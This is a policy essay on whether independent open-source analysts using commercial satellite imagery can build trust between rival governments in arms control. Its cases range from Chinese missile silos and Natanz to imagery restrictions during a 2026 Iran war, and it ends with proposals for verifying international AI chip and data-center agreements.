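An analyst can give evidence of her independence by publicly showing that her own government is wrong, because a government that controlled her would normally stop her. Economists call this a costly signal, since an analyst steered by her government would find it much harder to send. Asserting her independence wouldn't prove it, because a steered analyst would say the same.

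In 2003 and 2004, the Pentagon's annual reports on China's military cited a claim that China had developed and tested a "parasitic microsatellite", a small satellite that would attach itself to a larger one and disrupt or destroy it on command. The only source the Pentagon gave was a Hong Kong newspaper story from January 2001. Kulacki and Wright (2004), who both worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, examined that story in *A Military Intelligence Failure*. It and more than 70 others like it in Chinese sources appeared to come from a single internet bulletin board, which a self-described space enthusiast ran from a small town in Anhui province.

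The case illustrates a rule that JASON, a panel of scientists advising the US government, set out ten years later. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON warned that analysts must confirm that two or more sources are independent, because reposting the same information adds no credibility. The 70 stories appeared independent but amounted to one source. Anyone who read Chinese could also easily check Kulacki and Wright's rebuttal by tracing the same sources.

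A year later, the group examined a quotation about anti-satellite weapons that a US Air Force intelligence center had highlighted in a report. Its researchers located the Chinese original, which was neither official nor authoritative, and found that a mistranslation had significantly changed the quotation's meaning (Union of Concerned Scientists, *New Questions About U.S. Intelligence on China*, 2005). By then the Pentagon had withdrawn the parasite claim from its annual report, although Kulacki and Wright (2005) note that the report still said China intended to deploy anti-satellite systems.

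The Pentagon had reason to worry about that broader point, and China tested an anti-satellite weapon in January 2007. The test did not refute Kulacki and Wright, who had shown only that the evidence for a parasite satellite was bad. The Union of Concerned Scientists had taken no position on whether China was developing one.

The odds example can also show how much such a rebuttal might help an analyst's reputation, again with invented numbers. Suppose a Chinese official thinks an American analyst is equally likely to be independent or steered. An independent analyst has a 1 in 5 chance of publishing a rebuttal like this, and a steered one has a 1 in 50 chance. After reading it, the official should lower the estimated chance that the analyst is steered from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If that analyst later reported a hidden site, and nobody could check the evidence, the official's belief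 that the site exists would rise to 44 percent, instead of the 21 percent it would reach without the rebuttal.

But a clever government might occasionally let its friends criticize it to build their reputations. If steered analysts had a 1 in 10 chance of publishing such a rebuttal, the official's suspicion would fall only to 33 percent, and the later report would raise belief only to 27 percent. The value of the signal therefore depends on how much the criticism hurts the government. The parasite satellite was a small matter by this measure. The *Washington Post*, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Chinese parasitic micro satellite* (2004), called it "only a passing reference" in the Pentagon's report, if a provocative one. An American analyst who revealed a site that Washington had left off a treaty declaration would send a far stronger signal.

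Analysts who are independent of the Pentagon may still not be neutral. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed weapons in space, so a weaker Chinese threat helped its case. Kulacki had lived and worked in China for more than 12 years, arranging scholarly exchanges, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted when it published his *Lost in Translation* (2006). This helped him read the sources, but it could have made a suspicious American wonder whose side he was on. The group's reaction to China's 2007 test is better evidence that it was even-handed. It objected sharply and called on Beijing to drop its research into space weapons, according to OODA Loop's *Scientists decry China satellite-killer*.

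Jeffrey Lewis's record gives a Chinese reader even more reason to believe him. In November 2007, he and Kulacki drew on discussions with Chinese technical experts to argue that China's weapon test was not conclusive evidence of a growing threat to the United States, SpaceNews reported. In 2021, he and Eveleth revealed the silos at Yumen. Anyone in Beijing who then called him a Pentagon mouthpiece would have had to explain his 2007 argument.

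Other researchers have tested American statements against pictures or documents. After a missile attack on the American air base at Ain al-Asad in Iraq in January 2020, the US government at first denied serious harm to the base or its soldiers. Kubiak credits researchers who analyzed satellite images with forcing officials to reveal the extent of the damage. The images could show wrecked buildings but not injured soldiers, so they could disprove at most the claim about the base. In 2010, Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris calculated that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads. They were about to publish when the Obama administration declassified the real number, 5,113. A foreign reader could take this as a test of their method, but the method works better on the United States, which publishes budget documents and answers Freedom of Information Act requests, than on China.

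American analysts can embarrass Washington and keep their jobs, but researchers in China would take a much greater risk by embarrassing Beijing. Gottemoeller raised a version of this problem when she warned that restrictions on citizens' freedoms would limit what they could contribute to verification in some countries. Chinese analysts would therefore find it much harder to earn trust in Washington than American analysts would in Beijing, yet an agreement between the two governments would need analysts on both sides who can believably challenge official declarations.

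### What a second image cannot settle

A second image can show a rival that the first one was real, but not what the building is for, whether the agreement covers it or why the analyst looked there.

Two governments could agree on which launches took place and still disagree about whether anyone had broken the rules of the Hague Code of Conduct, a political agreement on missiles. Its members notify each other before they launch ballistic missiles or space rockets. In 2018, Germany used open sources to count launches and compared the count with the notifications. According to Kubiak, this let members measure how well states were keeping their promise and raise possible gaps. But it also raised questions about definitions, such as what counts as a ballistic missile and which launches require notification.

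Rivals can agree on measurements more easily than on conclusions. Gottemoeller described how Tamara Patton, a master's student in California, turned free satellite images of Pakistan's Khushab plutonium complex into a three-dimensional model, using basic trigonometry to calculate the buildings' dimensions. A Pakistani engineer could repeat the trigonometry and get the same results. But to estimate how much plutonium the complex could make, Patton also had to judge what was inside the buildings, and the engineer could reasonably disagree with that judgment. Even Lewis and Eveleth, who trusted each other and had the same images, disagreed about how many missiles China would put in its silos.

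Kubiak argues that an intelligence tip need not taint an analyst's work, because the analyst will either find evidence at the site or not. She is right when the question is whether a site exists, because the silos at Yumen are there regardless of what started the rumors in Washington. But a government that supplies the tips can decide which country's secrets are exposed, which would worsen the selective gaze that Al-Sayed and colleagues describe.

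Openness can also help people who want to deceive. Stubbs and Drell worried that a state might tamper with data coming from a rival's territory to plant signs of a violation. Their main defense was to use many sensors, so that a few false ones would stand out. That could work for a network of thousands of phones, but it offers less protection when only two or three companies have photographed a site. According to Kubiak, some published analyses of missile strikes during the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh repeated official propaganda or made it look more credible. New Paradigms Forum's *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena* calls good open-source work persuasive "at least among responsible expert audiences", a narrower group than the public or the politicians who decide how to respond.

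An analyst who reports nothing is harder to trust than one who reports a finding. Gottemoeller imagined a "public verification challenge", in which a state would invite its own citizens to search for missiles it might have hidden in the woods. Her model was a 2009 contest by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology located ten red balloons across the United States in less than nine hours. The team knew when to stop because DARPA had announced the number of balloons, but nobody outside the government knows how many sites are missing from a declaration. Gottemoeller wanted international supervision of any challenge because a government might manipulate it.

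Kubiak suggests that separate teams should interpret the same data in parallel and compare their conclusions. This would help most if some of the interpreters came from the rival country. People from China took part in a training course that the Federation of American Scientists held in Montreal in June 2026. In the late 1980s, the Federation and the Natural Resources Defense Council also worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on ways to verify deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and the Council installed seismic monitors around Soviet nuclear test sites. In 1984 the Council had begun publishing details of America's own arsenal, which may have made it a more acceptable partner for Moscow.

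## The case that a rival will distrust them as much as a spy agency

Most nongovernmental researchers who study weapons programs work in the United States or Western Europe. They buy many of their images from companies that also sell to armies and intelligence services, and some researchers have advised governments. Officials in Beijing or Moscow could reasonably wonder how independent these researchers are of spy agencies.

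Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian make a careful version of this argument in *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*. They object that analysts mostly investigate countries that Washington and its allies already worry about, which can deepen mistrust between states even if every report is accurate. They don't accuse analysts of faking evidence or taking orders. Weaker countries may also trust the analysts less because the demand for openness comes from powerful countries.

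### Where analysts look

Al-Sayed and her co-authors describe a cycle in which a government's policy toward an adversary, or sometimes a specific tip, leads analysts to buy images of that country. The analysts publish their conclusions through the media, politicians discuss them and call for an investigation, and the investigation raises new questions that start the cycle again. The discovery of China's silos fits much of this pattern. Rumors in Washington prompted the search that led to Yumen, and one of the finders wrote for the Carnegie Corporation of New York that hundreds of news outlets around the world covered the results.

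The cycle may feed a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself frighten another into arming. American commanders could cite the silos when they asked for new missiles, and China could cite those missiles when it built more silos. But US officials had warned about China's build-up for years before anyone published a picture of Yumen. The analysts informed the public and other governments much more than they informed the Pentagon, so they probably bear little of the blame for any arms race.

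The phrase "selective gaze" comes from Rothe and Shim's *Sensing the ground* (2018), which studied human rights and environmental groups, not weapons analysts. For human rights, they classified satellite projects by Amnesty International and the American Association for the Advancement of Science according to region, type of abuse, method and image source. In the examples they discuss, organizations from rich countries watched only states in the Global South. They conclude that this activism reinforces the way powerful states look at the world, although its supporters believe it challenges those states. Rothe and Shim acknowledge that their classification was partly subjective. They also mention people who monitored powerful states, such as Adrian Myers, who used Google Earth to study the American prison camp at Guantánamo Bay.

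The evidence for nuclear analysts is thinner. Al-Sayed and colleagues based their report on a workshop and their own reflections, not on a count of which countries analysts study. Some of the best-known work in the field, including the first Nuclear Weapons Databook and the estimate of 5,100 American warheads, was about the United States, but those researchers mostly counted weapons that everyone knew existed. The search for unknown sites matters most for a declaration, and it has concentrated on countries such as China, Iran and North Korea.

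Uneven searching can make one state look much worse than another that has cheated just as much. Suppose two states each fail to declare ten sites, which are spread evenly across their territory. Analysts search 90 percent of the first country and 20 percent of the second, and find 80 percent of the sites in the areas they search. On average, they will find 7.2 sites in the first country and 1.6 in the second. All the reports are true, but a newspaper reader would think that the first state had cheated more than four times as much.

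A reader who knew how much of each country the analysts had searched could correct the error, since 7.2 divided by 0.9 and 1.6 divided by 0.2 both equal eight. Analysts could therefore answer much of this criticism by publishing a map of where they had looked, including the places where they found nothing. A block-by-block search like Eveleth's of Inner Mongolia would produce such a map.

### When secrecy counts as evidence

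Al-Sayed and colleagues also criticize what they call the "clandestineness" narrative, an idea they take from a 2020 article by Lawrence. In this narrative, anything a state hides is suspicious and threatening, while openness is evidence of innocence. But concealment is evidence of a violation only to the extent that violators conceal more than other states do, and all nuclear powers keep secrets about their forces. Even a cover over a building site may have an ordinary purpose, like the domes in China that kept fresh concrete from freezing.

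The objection is weaker against analysts who check a declaration than against analysts who report on states with no duty to disclose. If a state has promised to list all its sites of a certain kind, hiding one is itself a violation. China had made no such promise in 2021, so it broke no rule by not disclosing the silos.

Some analysts already avoid treating a puzzling image as proof. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* examines satellite images of activity relevant to the nuclear test ban and concludes that much of it remains ambiguous, with several explanations that neither images nor other open sources can rule out. But it then says the findings highlight the crucial role of transparency. This comes close to the attitude that Al-Sayed and colleagues criticize, because it treats an analyst's uncertainty as a reason for the watched state to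 explain itself.

### Who controls the pictures

Companies have taken over much of the work of photographing the Earth, but governments still have influence over it. Olbrich (2018) criticizes talk of a "geospatial revolution" in satellite imagery for separating the technology from politics. According to Ballinger and Toombs (2026), in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See*, the US government is the American image companies' "biggest customer", which gives its requests a lot of weight. Defense and intelligence is also the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, growing more than 50 percent in a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026).

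Some of this money comes from outside the United States. In November 2026, Planet Labs (2026) announced a larger contract with a European defense and intelligence customer. American demand can also fall. The White House cut funds for commercial images at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs U.S. spy satellites, and a House committee tried to restore them, according to Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025). A company that depends on such decisions has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who make them.

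The US government also has legal power over the companies. Since 1992, every American operator has needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The license includes "shutter control", which lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons. Because such an order restricts a satellite operator rather than a news publisher, it largely avoids the constitutional protection of the press. CJR reports that the government has never formally used this power. A 2020 rule change limited any restriction to the smallest area and shortest period necessary.

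The government has also kept satellite images off the market by buying them. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, it bought exclusive rights to all images of the country from Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could photograph it in high resolution.

Israel is the only country whose territory American law specifically protects from commercial satellite imaging. According to the specialist blog KeepTrack, NOAA used to forbid images of Israel sharper than 2 meters per pixel. It relaxed the limit to 0.4 meters after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight other countries already sold sharper images. The change allowed 25 times as many pixels on a given building. Project Ploughshares' *Tracking human rights violations with no certain access to satellite data* reports that Micah Farfour, Amnesty International's remote sensing adviser, was also worried that companies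 and popular platforms had blurred important areas of Israel more than the law required.

In early 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid for Ukraine, the United States suspended the country's access to unclassified satellite images that the US government had bought. Maxar had restored the service by March 12, according to *Maxar відновила доступ до супутникових знімків для України* (Коваленко, 2025). The suspension is limited evidence about independent analysts, because Washington ended access it was paying for and did not forbid companies to sell images. In May 2024, Ukraine had announced that unnamed satellite companies had agreed, at its request, to limit the distribution of images of its territory, which it feared Russia could exploit.

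### What American companies withheld during the Iran war

The 2026 restrictions directly affected independent analysts. On March 6, six days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran and nearby allied bases. The company said it had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson said no government had required the change, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

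On April 4, Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, this time to comply with a request from the US government (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite Firm Planet Labs to Indefinitely Withhold Iran War Images*). The new rule also covered images taken since about March 9. Planet said the request was voluntary and had gone to all satellite image providers.

Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted images of the Middle East, but it told CJR that it had received no explicit request from Washington and was following policies it had held for years. The two companies' statements are hard to reconcile. Officials may have been less explicit with Vantor, or Vantor may already have been doing what they wanted. Several government agencies declined to comment, so outsiders, including any foreign official deciding whether to trust American images, could not tell how much pressure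 there had been.

The companies said they wanted to prevent adversaries from using the pictures to attack American and allied forces. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Lewis and Eveleth worked on the silos, accepted that aim but thought a two-week delay was enough to achieve it. He guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing discoveries. Lair could not know the government's motives, but there had been such discoveries. In the first days of the war, journalists used commercial images to show damage to American bases, and to show that the United States had probably hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing about 175 people. The Pentagon initially disputed that it had hit the school, but news organizations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion as the journalists, according to the Global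 Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet was restoring its images of the region, but the restoration was still partial in November, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). The restrictions had also covered places beyond the American bases, including Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use the images to assess harm to civilians, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

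A two-week delay in releasing images would hardly matter to someone looking for an undeclared missile base. Eveleth found the silos at Yumen 15 months after construction began, and they would still have been there two weeks later. A gap of several months could do more harm, even though the buildings remain visible afterward. At Jilantai, workers left one telltale hole uncovered for only about a month. If a company never released the images from that month, analysts would see a hall in the desert but have much less evidence of what was inside.

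Planet also released some images case by case during the indefinite hold, for urgent needs or in the public interest. This gave the company new influence over what analysts could discover. Analysts normally choose where to look and then buy the picture, but during the hold they had to persuade a company with large military contracts that they should have it.

### Pictures that Washington could not withhold

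Analysts and journalists continued to investigate the war with images from other sources. Some used free images from Europe's Copernicus program, which includes the Sentinel satellites. Others paid the French operator of Airbus satellites a few hundred dollars per image, or bought images from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany.

The *Washington Post* even used satellite images of damage to American bases that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. Reporters worked out the location of 128 images and compared 109 of them with images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). The newspaper documented damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

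This strongly supports the claim that who paid for an image does not affect whether it is true. Iran was at war with the United States and had an obvious reason to exaggerate the damage, but before-and-after comparisons suggested that its pictures were genuine. An American newspaper could then use them to correct its own government's account. The reporters also used older Planet images to find ten damaged or destroyed structures that did not appear in the pictures Iran had released, so a set of genuine images from a hostile source can still be incomplete.

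The coarse European images could confirm that a large building had burned but could not show smaller damage. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that recent images from Planet would have let the team work more precisely and with full confidence. An analyst looking for an undeclared site would also face a harder problem, because the *Post* knew from Iran's pictures where to look.

Chinese companies have also become suppliers of satellite images. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the places that American companies had stopped showing. The Chinese firm MizarVision published images of American military activity during the war. In May 2026, the United States sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese firms, accusing them of providing satellite images to Iran.

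American politicians have also put pressure on European suppliers. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, the House Select Committee on China (2026) presented a simulation and concluded that Airbus was the most plausible source of satellite pictures of American forces that a Chinese firm had published. But according to the committee's *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of US Military Assets to China*, the simulation identified moments when a satellite could have taken a picture, which is not evidence that it did. The Chinese firm had not disclosed where its images came from, which made them harder to trace than ordinary commercial images, although anyone could still compare them with other images of the same base.

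A Chinese company would probably be as reluctant to reveal a secret Chinese base as an American company would be to defy the Pentagon. Chinese images are useful to a skeptical reader mainly because Beijing and Washington have different things to hide. A site that both governments wanted to hide would be much harder to find, but rivals rarely want to protect the same site.

### Who employs and funds the analysts

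Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* (2019) lists the people who search for secret nuclear activity from outside government. They include students, hobbyists, professors, companies and political opposition groups, along with former senior officials who have informal links to policy makers and intelligence leaders. Some want profit or have a political cause, and others see their work as a way to protect the United States. Newspapers may call both a professor and a retired intelligence chief independent experts, but a foreign official would have good reason to treat them differently.

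Jeffrey Lewis sat on the US Secretary of State's International Security Advisory Board from 2022 to 2025, according to the biography beside the article he wrote with Eveleth. He joined after the discovery of the Yumen silos, so the position can't have influenced that work, although a suspicious reader might call it a reward. Lewis also belongs to a US National Academies committee that holds dialogues with counterparts in China, Russia and India. Those contacts could help him understand Chinese concerns, and they let some Chinese experts judge him for themselves.

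Lewis and Eveleth's page also lists Lewis as a member of the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. This affiliation gives little reason to doubt a finding about missile silos. It would matter more if he investigated AI data centers, because an American declaration of AI chips would have to include the ones Anthropic uses. A Chinese official could ask whether someone at Anthropic would look as hard for undeclared chips in the United States as in China. The affiliation doesn't show that he would be biased, and readers can take it into account because he discloses it.

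Epoch AI, whose databases track the world's AI chips, has received funding from a company it studies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed to test AI models. Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024 but did not publicly disclose OpenAI's support until the following month. This has no direct bearing on its chip count, but it is a reason for groups that want to check declarations to publish their funders and clients before anyone asks.

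Private funding can make analysts less dependent on governments, but it does not remove every doubt. Open Nuclear Network, for example, is a program of One Earth Future (Shin, Fowler and Pasquali, 2022, *Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring*). Foundations can still influence which countries researchers study, because they decide which projects to fund.

Bill Greer, who used to work at Maxar, wants to provide satellite imagery that doesn't depend on governments. He co-founded Common Space, a non-profit that plans a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups. It intends to avoid government money and to be based outside American jurisdiction, but it still has to raise enough money to build and launch the satellite.

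### Analysts outside the West

Al-Sayed and colleagues describe the field as mostly, but not entirely, Western. Sundaresan, Srinivasan and Jasani, two of whom worked at the National Institute of Advanced Studies in Bangalore, India, published *Monitoring Uranium Mining and Milling using Commercial Observation Satellites* in 2015. Brazil gives away images from its civil satellites, and Al-Sayed and colleagues suggest a regional conference to explore what Latin American researchers could contribute.

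Russia also has open-source analysts. In February 2025, the PIR Center (2025), a Moscow think tank, finished a report on open-source methods for students in a master's program it runs with MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university. The report calls American experts' discovery of possible deployment areas for Chinese ICBMs a notable achievement of the field. A Russian institution with links to the state thus praised American research that Chinese state media had condemned.

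But the finding was about China, so Russia gave up nothing by accepting it. The center's other two examples are studies of missiles in Iran and North Korea. The US government worries about all three countries, and none of the examples is about Russia or the United States. Adding analysts from more countries will do little to balance the field if they learn from the same examples and choose the same targets.

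Joint work may help more. Podvig, who trained as a physicist in Moscow, and Eveleth wrote a chapter on open-source data for a report by the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Another contributor to the report worked at a Moscow research institute, and a third had been a senior adviser in the US Defense Department. The German government paid for the project. A reader could not easily dismiss the whole group as speaking for one government, but its members wrote about methods and did not accuse anyone of hiding a site.

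Analysts from rival countries could make up for each other's uneven choice of targets without working together. In the earlier example, one group searched 90 percent of the first country and 20 percent of the second. Suppose a group from the other side did the reverse, choosing its areas independently. Together they would search 92 percent of each country, missing only 8 percent (0.1 × 0.8). Each group would remain biased, but a reader who combined their findings would get a fair comparison. However, analysts in China or Russia risk far more by exposing their own governments, so the system would depend heavily on each side watching the other.

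### What a rival still has reason to distrust

The critics' case is weakest when an analyst reports a building and publishes its coordinates, because a rival can check the location for itself. A rival has better reason to be suspicious when analysts report nothing, especially about the United States.

Suppose an official in a country without its own satellites thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Washington has left a site off its declaration. American analysts search the United States and find nothing. If they had a 60 percent chance of finding such a site, and they never raise false alarms, the official should lower her estimate to about 4 percent. But if she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington would persuade companies to withhold the relevant images, her estimate should fall only to about 7 percent. If she is certain that it would, her estimate should stay at 10 percent.

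Her concern has some basis, because the images withheld during the Iran war covered American bases. However, hiding a site inside the United States this way would be harder in peacetime. Planet told its customers about the restrictions in 2026, and a similar announcement about part of Nevada would immediately draw attention to the area. Foreign companies could also photograph it, and China has its own satellites, so Beijing would depend on American companies less than most governments would.

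American analysts would also have to search their own country thoroughly. Otherwise, their reporting no violations there would be little evidence that it had complied. Al-Sayed and colleagues warn that monitoring may promote distrust if citizens don't use it to hold their own governments to account. A group could largely meet that objection by publishing its search of the United States alongside its search of China.

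## The case for letting public findings trigger official checks

A government that distrusts an analyst can still use her report by pointing its own satellite at the coordinates she published, so her finding only has to give officials a reason to look. Podvig and Eveleth take roughly this position in their chapter on open-source data. They expect states to keep judging each other's compliance by their own means, but they see several uses for public data in that process.

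### A common reference for rivals

According to Podvig and Eveleth, a state that joins an arms control agreement will probably rely only on data providers it fully controls. Planet showed that it does not meet this standard for any government except that of the United States when it withheld images of the Middle East at American request.

Public data can still help rivals write the rules of an agreement. Negotiators need to know what each side can see from space, but neither side wants to reveal how good its satellites are. Podvig and Eveleth suggest using commercial satellites as the standard, because a spy satellite should detect anything a commercial one can. In an AI agreement, the two sides might accept that commercial images reliably show data centers above a certain size. They could then monitor those sites by satellite and reserve inspections for smaller ones.

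Public images can also replace secret ones. In August 2019, an Iranian satellite launch failed, and the US government released a very detailed picture of the scene, apparently from one of its spy satellites. Independent researchers had already found the failure in commercial images. Podvig and Eveleth conclude that Washington could have pointed to those images and kept its better picture secret.

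In a dispute, both governments could argue over a satellite image that either can buy. States have rarely tried this, partly because few compliance disputes depend on something visible in satellite images. The United States and Russia both showed unclassified images in the dispute that ended the INF Treaty in 2019, but this did not settle it.

### Who answers for a mistaken report

Podvig and Eveleth worry that independent analysts are less accountable than governments. A government may play down a violation to save a treaty, or exaggerate one to gain leverage on another issue. But at least in theory, its judgment about compliance comes from a process that reflects the country's interests, and somebody has to answer for it. Outsiders find it harder to tell what motivates a private group, even one that is open about its mission. Other researchers can review the group's work, but they may not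 be able to afford the same images or understand the software that processed them.

Publication also limits governments' options. Two states might prefer to settle a minor violation quietly, but that becomes difficult once newspapers have reported it. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) draws on the INF dispute to advise states to raise concerns early and, where possible, confidentially, because public accusations tend to harden into fixed positions.

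An analyst could reduce this problem by giving her evidence to inspectors a few weeks before she publishes it. Security researchers often do the same when they find a flaw in a company's software. A fixed publication date would stop the inspectors from burying the finding.

Official checks also make the analyst's lack of accountability less dangerous. Governments that act directly on a mistaken report could lose the agreement, whereas inspectors who treat it only as a suggestion of where they might look would just waste a trip.

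### When a state invites the public to check

A state can also use public monitoring to defend itself. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig describe "demonstrative verification", in which a state makes a clear commitment, publishes a procedure for proving that it is complying, and carries out that procedure where anybody can watch. This requires neither a treaty nor foreign inspectors.

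The main example is a state with 300 missile silos that promises to put missiles in no more than 100 of them. It publishes the location of every silo and privately lists 200 empty ones. It then adds a long random number to each entry on the private list and converts the result into a hash, a code that anyone with the entry and its number can calculate but nobody can feasibly reverse. By publishing the 200 hashes, the state commits itself to the list without revealing which silos are empty.

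Every six months, a random number from a public source, such as one at the University of Chile, is used to pick two entries. The state reveals them, and anyone can check that they match the published hashes. The random number also determines which of the two silos the state must open the next day. Satellites could photograph the open silo, or a crew could stream the opening live and leave a painted marker beside it for satellites to find later. After ten years, the state would have opened only 20 silos.

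Patton and Podvig argue that one day is too short to empty a silo after the draw. They estimate that removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more, so a one-day gap leaves little margin and a shorter one would be safer.

Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles in its silos. Its list of empty silos needs 200 entries, but only 150 silos are empty. If it fills the list with 50 loaded silos, each demonstration has a 1 in 4 chance of exposing one. Ten demonstrations, spread over five years, would have about a 94 percent chance of catching the state (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

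A state could cheat more cleverly by listing 50 of the empty silos twice. The added random numbers would give the duplicates different hashes, and every silo the state opened would really be empty. Patton and Podvig have the state reveal two entries to guard against this, but they concede that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. In this example, the chance is 1 in 400 per demonstration, or about 5 percent over ten years if the state makes a new list each time. Revealing 20 entries would raise the chance to nearly 40 percent per demonstration, but it would expose many more empty silos.

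Patton and Podvig suggest that China could use such a procedure to show that most of its new silos are unarmed. This would address the question that satellite images of closed silos have left open since 2021. Outsiders would still have to search for unlisted silos, because a demonstration tests only the sites on China's list.

The same report proposes that states put heavy barriers in front of their nuclear weapons bunkers. Reflectors on the barriers might let radar satellites detect whether the barriers had moved by even a few millimeters, although researchers still need to test this. If it works, a state could use similar barriers to show that it had not taken AI chips out of a declared warehouse.

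### How the IAEA handles outside information

The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a process for using outside information to prompt inspections. Its staff collect news reports, scientific papers, trade data and commercial images, and some governments give them intelligence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states have told it and to plan inspections.

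The staff compare this material with the state's declaration. The additional protocols that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret program made the comparison more useful, because they require states to report on much more of their nuclear industry. A building in a satellite image might match a declared plant, or it might be something the state hasn't reported.

If the agency finds an inconsistency, it asks the state to explain. Under an additional protocol, it must do this before it requests access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It also cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond. If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors can ask to visit, usually with 24 hours' notice. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's governing board can refer it to the UN Security Council.

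Inspectors still cannot force their way in. In February 1993, after the United States had provided satellite images, the agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's request showed every government that North Korea would not allow the inspection, although the agency never found out what was at the sites.

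### Natanz, 2002–2003

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities near Natanz and Arak. The council is an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government. In September, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked an Iranian vice president about both sites. Iran agreed to a visit, which was planned for October but delayed until the following February.

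In December, while the agency was still waiting, the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, published commercial images of Natanz. The exiles had described the site as a plant for making nuclear fuel. The institute's analysts saw that workers were building large underground halls, and concluded that Iran probably planned to enrich uranium there with gas centrifuges. These machines can produce fuel for power stations or, if they run for longer, material for bombs.

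ElBaradei reached Natanz on February 21, 2003, just over six months after the exiles' announcement. The agency found more than 100 centrifuge casings installed in a pilot plant designed for about 1,000. Iran planned to put more than 50,000 centrifuges in the main plant.

ElBaradei had asked about the site three months before the images were published, so they did not start the official inquiry. The images corrected the exiles' account of what the site was for and let the public see the site before inspectors did, but only the inspectors' visit could show how far Iran had got.

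Journalists have since reported that Israeli intelligence gave the exiles their information, though the group credits its own sources inside Iran. If the journalists are right, a hostile state used a political group to publicize a secret while hiding its own role. The source of the tip did not change what ElBaradei saw, and Iran could not explain away a hall full of centrifuges by blaming Israel. But the source may well have affected which country had to explain itself.

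Iran's failure to disclose the construction was not clearly a violation, because its arrangement with the agency at the time required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. In June 2003, ElBaradei reported that Iran had broken its obligations in a different way, by failing to report uranium it had imported in 1991. An AI agreement would create the same problem if it required states to declare a data center only when they switched it on, because an analyst who found one under construction would not have found a violation.

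Delay gives a state time to alter a site before inspectors can test it. The exiles also named a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, where Iran did not let inspectors take samples until August 2003, after it had extensively renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted testing centrifuges there. AI chips leave no comparable residue, so an inspector who arrives after a state has moved them may find only an empty hall.

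### Where AI proposals put open sources

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements contain most of the parts needed for public findings to trigger official checks, but they seldom connect them. Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, and they class satellite imaging and the study of customs data as national technical means. They cite Open Nuclear Network's pictures of new tunnels at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site as a precedent for the imaging. They use this outside research as evidence that the technique works, but give outside researchers no role of their own. They propose challenge inspections, which one state can demand at short notice when it suspects another of cheating, as a separate category.

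In Baker and colleagues' scheme, inspectors visit suspicious sites identified through open sources and satellite images. They count this among 15 supplementary methods because a determined state could evade it. But evasion may expose the state in other ways. For example, a government that hid a data center underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with experience building underwater data centers, and someone at the company might reveal the project.

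*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* places less hope in searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that needs 100,000 H100 chips for a banned training run and spreads them over 20 sites. Each site would hold 5,000 chips and use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Such a site would hardly stand out, since they cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim (2023) that about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. They would therefore track chips from the factory onward and monitor construction as a second line of defense. If they are right, open-source analysts may be more useful for tracing chip shipments than for recognizing data centers.

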